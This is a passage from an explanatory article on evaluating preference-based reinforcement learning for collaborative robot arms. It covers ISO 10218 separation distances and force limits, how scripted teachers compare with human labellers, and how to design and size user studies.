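Waiting for a fourth answer adds delay. For a worker who is careful most of the time, it still loses less reward overall than not waiting, unless the worker changes more than about eight times in 1,000 deliveries.

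In their survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for robots that keep learning after deployment: adaptation speed, amount of forgetting, transition cost, and how often an update makes safety worse. They found no standard benchmark for continuous change, which makes published results on changing preferences hard to compare.

An evaluation should also report results for each person. If an arm always takes route B for nine careful workers and one hurried worker, the average loss is 0.04 per delivery, but the hurried worker loses 0.4 every time. Real workers, unlike PREC's scripted users, don't share a common scale for their scores, so it is safer to compare counts, such as how often each person stops the arm or pushes it away.

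### Limits that hold whatever the robot learns

Limits outside the learned reward have to protect people near the arm, because passing these tests doesn't make it safe to stand there and a trial with people can't prove that it is. If 14 people each receive 20 deliveries without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 93 deliveries.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition took in the earlier guidance on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. One approach it covers is to slow or stop the robot before a person can reach it. The distance this requires is roughly

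distance the person covers before the arm stops + distance the arm covers before it stops + a margin for measurement error and reaching

Suppose someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.13. With a margin of 0.1 metres, the arm has to begin stopping when they are 0.87 metres apart.

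Nobody can take a part from an arm that far away, so the last stretch of a delivery has to rely on the other approach, which allows contact but limits its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 gave separate limits for different parts of the body, including 140 newtons for a hand caught against something and 65 newtons for the face. A sharp part can injure someone even within these limits, so the engineer has to assess the gripper and its load as well as the arm.

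A separate safety controller should enforce the safety limits. To test this, the engineer can give the arm a deliberately bad reward that favors moving fast and getting close to people, then check with a dummy or force sensor that the limits still hold. The engineer should repeat the test after any update that could affect safety. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing a safety-critical ability.

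### How scripted teachers differ from people

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They collected answers from 2,033 people while a simulated robot learned to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The scripted teacher always chose the clip with the higher benchmark reward. In the table, 1 means the robot did as well as one trained directly on the benchmark reward.

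| Stage and teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People taught the robot better than the script did at the start, when the robot was mostly flailing, and worse at the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people helped early on by calling many pairs a tie, which the script never did. In the first round, people and the script gave the same label 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet running had the smallest performance gap between robots taught by people and by the script, so agreement between labels is a poor guide to how well a robot will learn. Training only on the pairs that people agreed about most didn't reliably help.

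Scoring by the benchmark reward favours the script, because the script bases its answers on that same reward. People may therefore have scored lower partly because they preferred different behaviour. But some of the gap was real error, since the robot they taught to "walk" ended up running, with both feet off the ground. Taking the majority answer from 50 people also hides most individual mistakes, which would remain when a worker at a bench answers alone.

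Newer results show a smaller difference on average. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people. With people instead of scripted teachers, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset but was slightly higher on a hopping dataset. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) likewise found crowd labels competitive with scripted ones in most environments.

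People also differ from scripted teachers in ways an average score doesn't show. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated robot movements using between four and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to movements with similar benchmark rewards. Cao and colleagues report that in some comparisons, most of their volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. Scripted teachers are useful for rejecting bad methods with little effort, but they can't show how well a method will suit a particular worker.

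### Designing a study with a real robot

The ranking paper cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with anyone but their authors. Other methods have had only small tests. Five students taught RIME's robot to backflip, and a single researcher tried the robot that follows recipe changes.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference worth finding. If everyone tries both methods, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs roughly

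number of people = 8 / d²

plus two or three more. Here d is the average difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. A medium difference of 0.5 takes about 34 people, and a large one of 0.8 takes about 15. Giving each method to a separate group would take about 64 people per group to detect the medium difference.

Dennler and colleagues used the design that needs fewer participants. Each of their 14 participants tried all the methods in random order without knowing the methods' names, rated each one straight afterwards, and ranked them at the end of each block. The participants were university students, and the researchers combined two quite different tasks to get enough data. Recruiting people who do the job would be better for a workbench study.

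The instructions in a study need as much care as the robot because they can change people's answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that people's preferences depend on what they think the machine can do, and that simple interventions change those beliefs. A worker who has seen the arm stop in time may accept route A more readily than one who hasn't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge clips by how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Their answers produced near-optimal behaviour more often than an untrained group's, while training people to add up the reward in each clip worked comparatively poorly. Everyone in a study should therefore get the same instructions and practice, and the published paper should include both.

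One session can't show whether the robot adapts when people's preferences change. The blind museum visitors' use of their guide robot changed between weekly visits, so three sessions over several weeks seem like a minimum. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026) review similar studies of chatbots that ran for three to 12 weeks. They warn that participants drop out, and that people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. If a fifth of the participants are likely to leave, a study that needs 34 to finish has to recruit 43. The researchers should also ask participants who leave why they did, since the people the robot serves worst may leave first.

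Studies should measure effort and trust as well as task success. The eight people who rated movements reported a workload of only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they were sitting at a screen with nothing else to do. A study of workers assembling parts should also count interruptions and the minutes spent teaching. A high trust score is a bad sign if a worker has stopped checking the arm even after it has brought several wrong parts.

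### Judging a published result

- How consistent were the test answers, and how close did the reward come to the best score they allowed?
- Did the researchers train a robot on the reward and look at what it did, including its new kinds of failure?
- Were the mistakes in the tests random, or did some depend on what people saw?
- If the paper claims to follow changing preferences, does it report false alarms when nothing changed?
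- How did the worst-served person fare?
- Who gave the feedback, how many of them were there, and did they work beside a real robot?
- Which safety limits would still hold if the learned reward were completely wrong?
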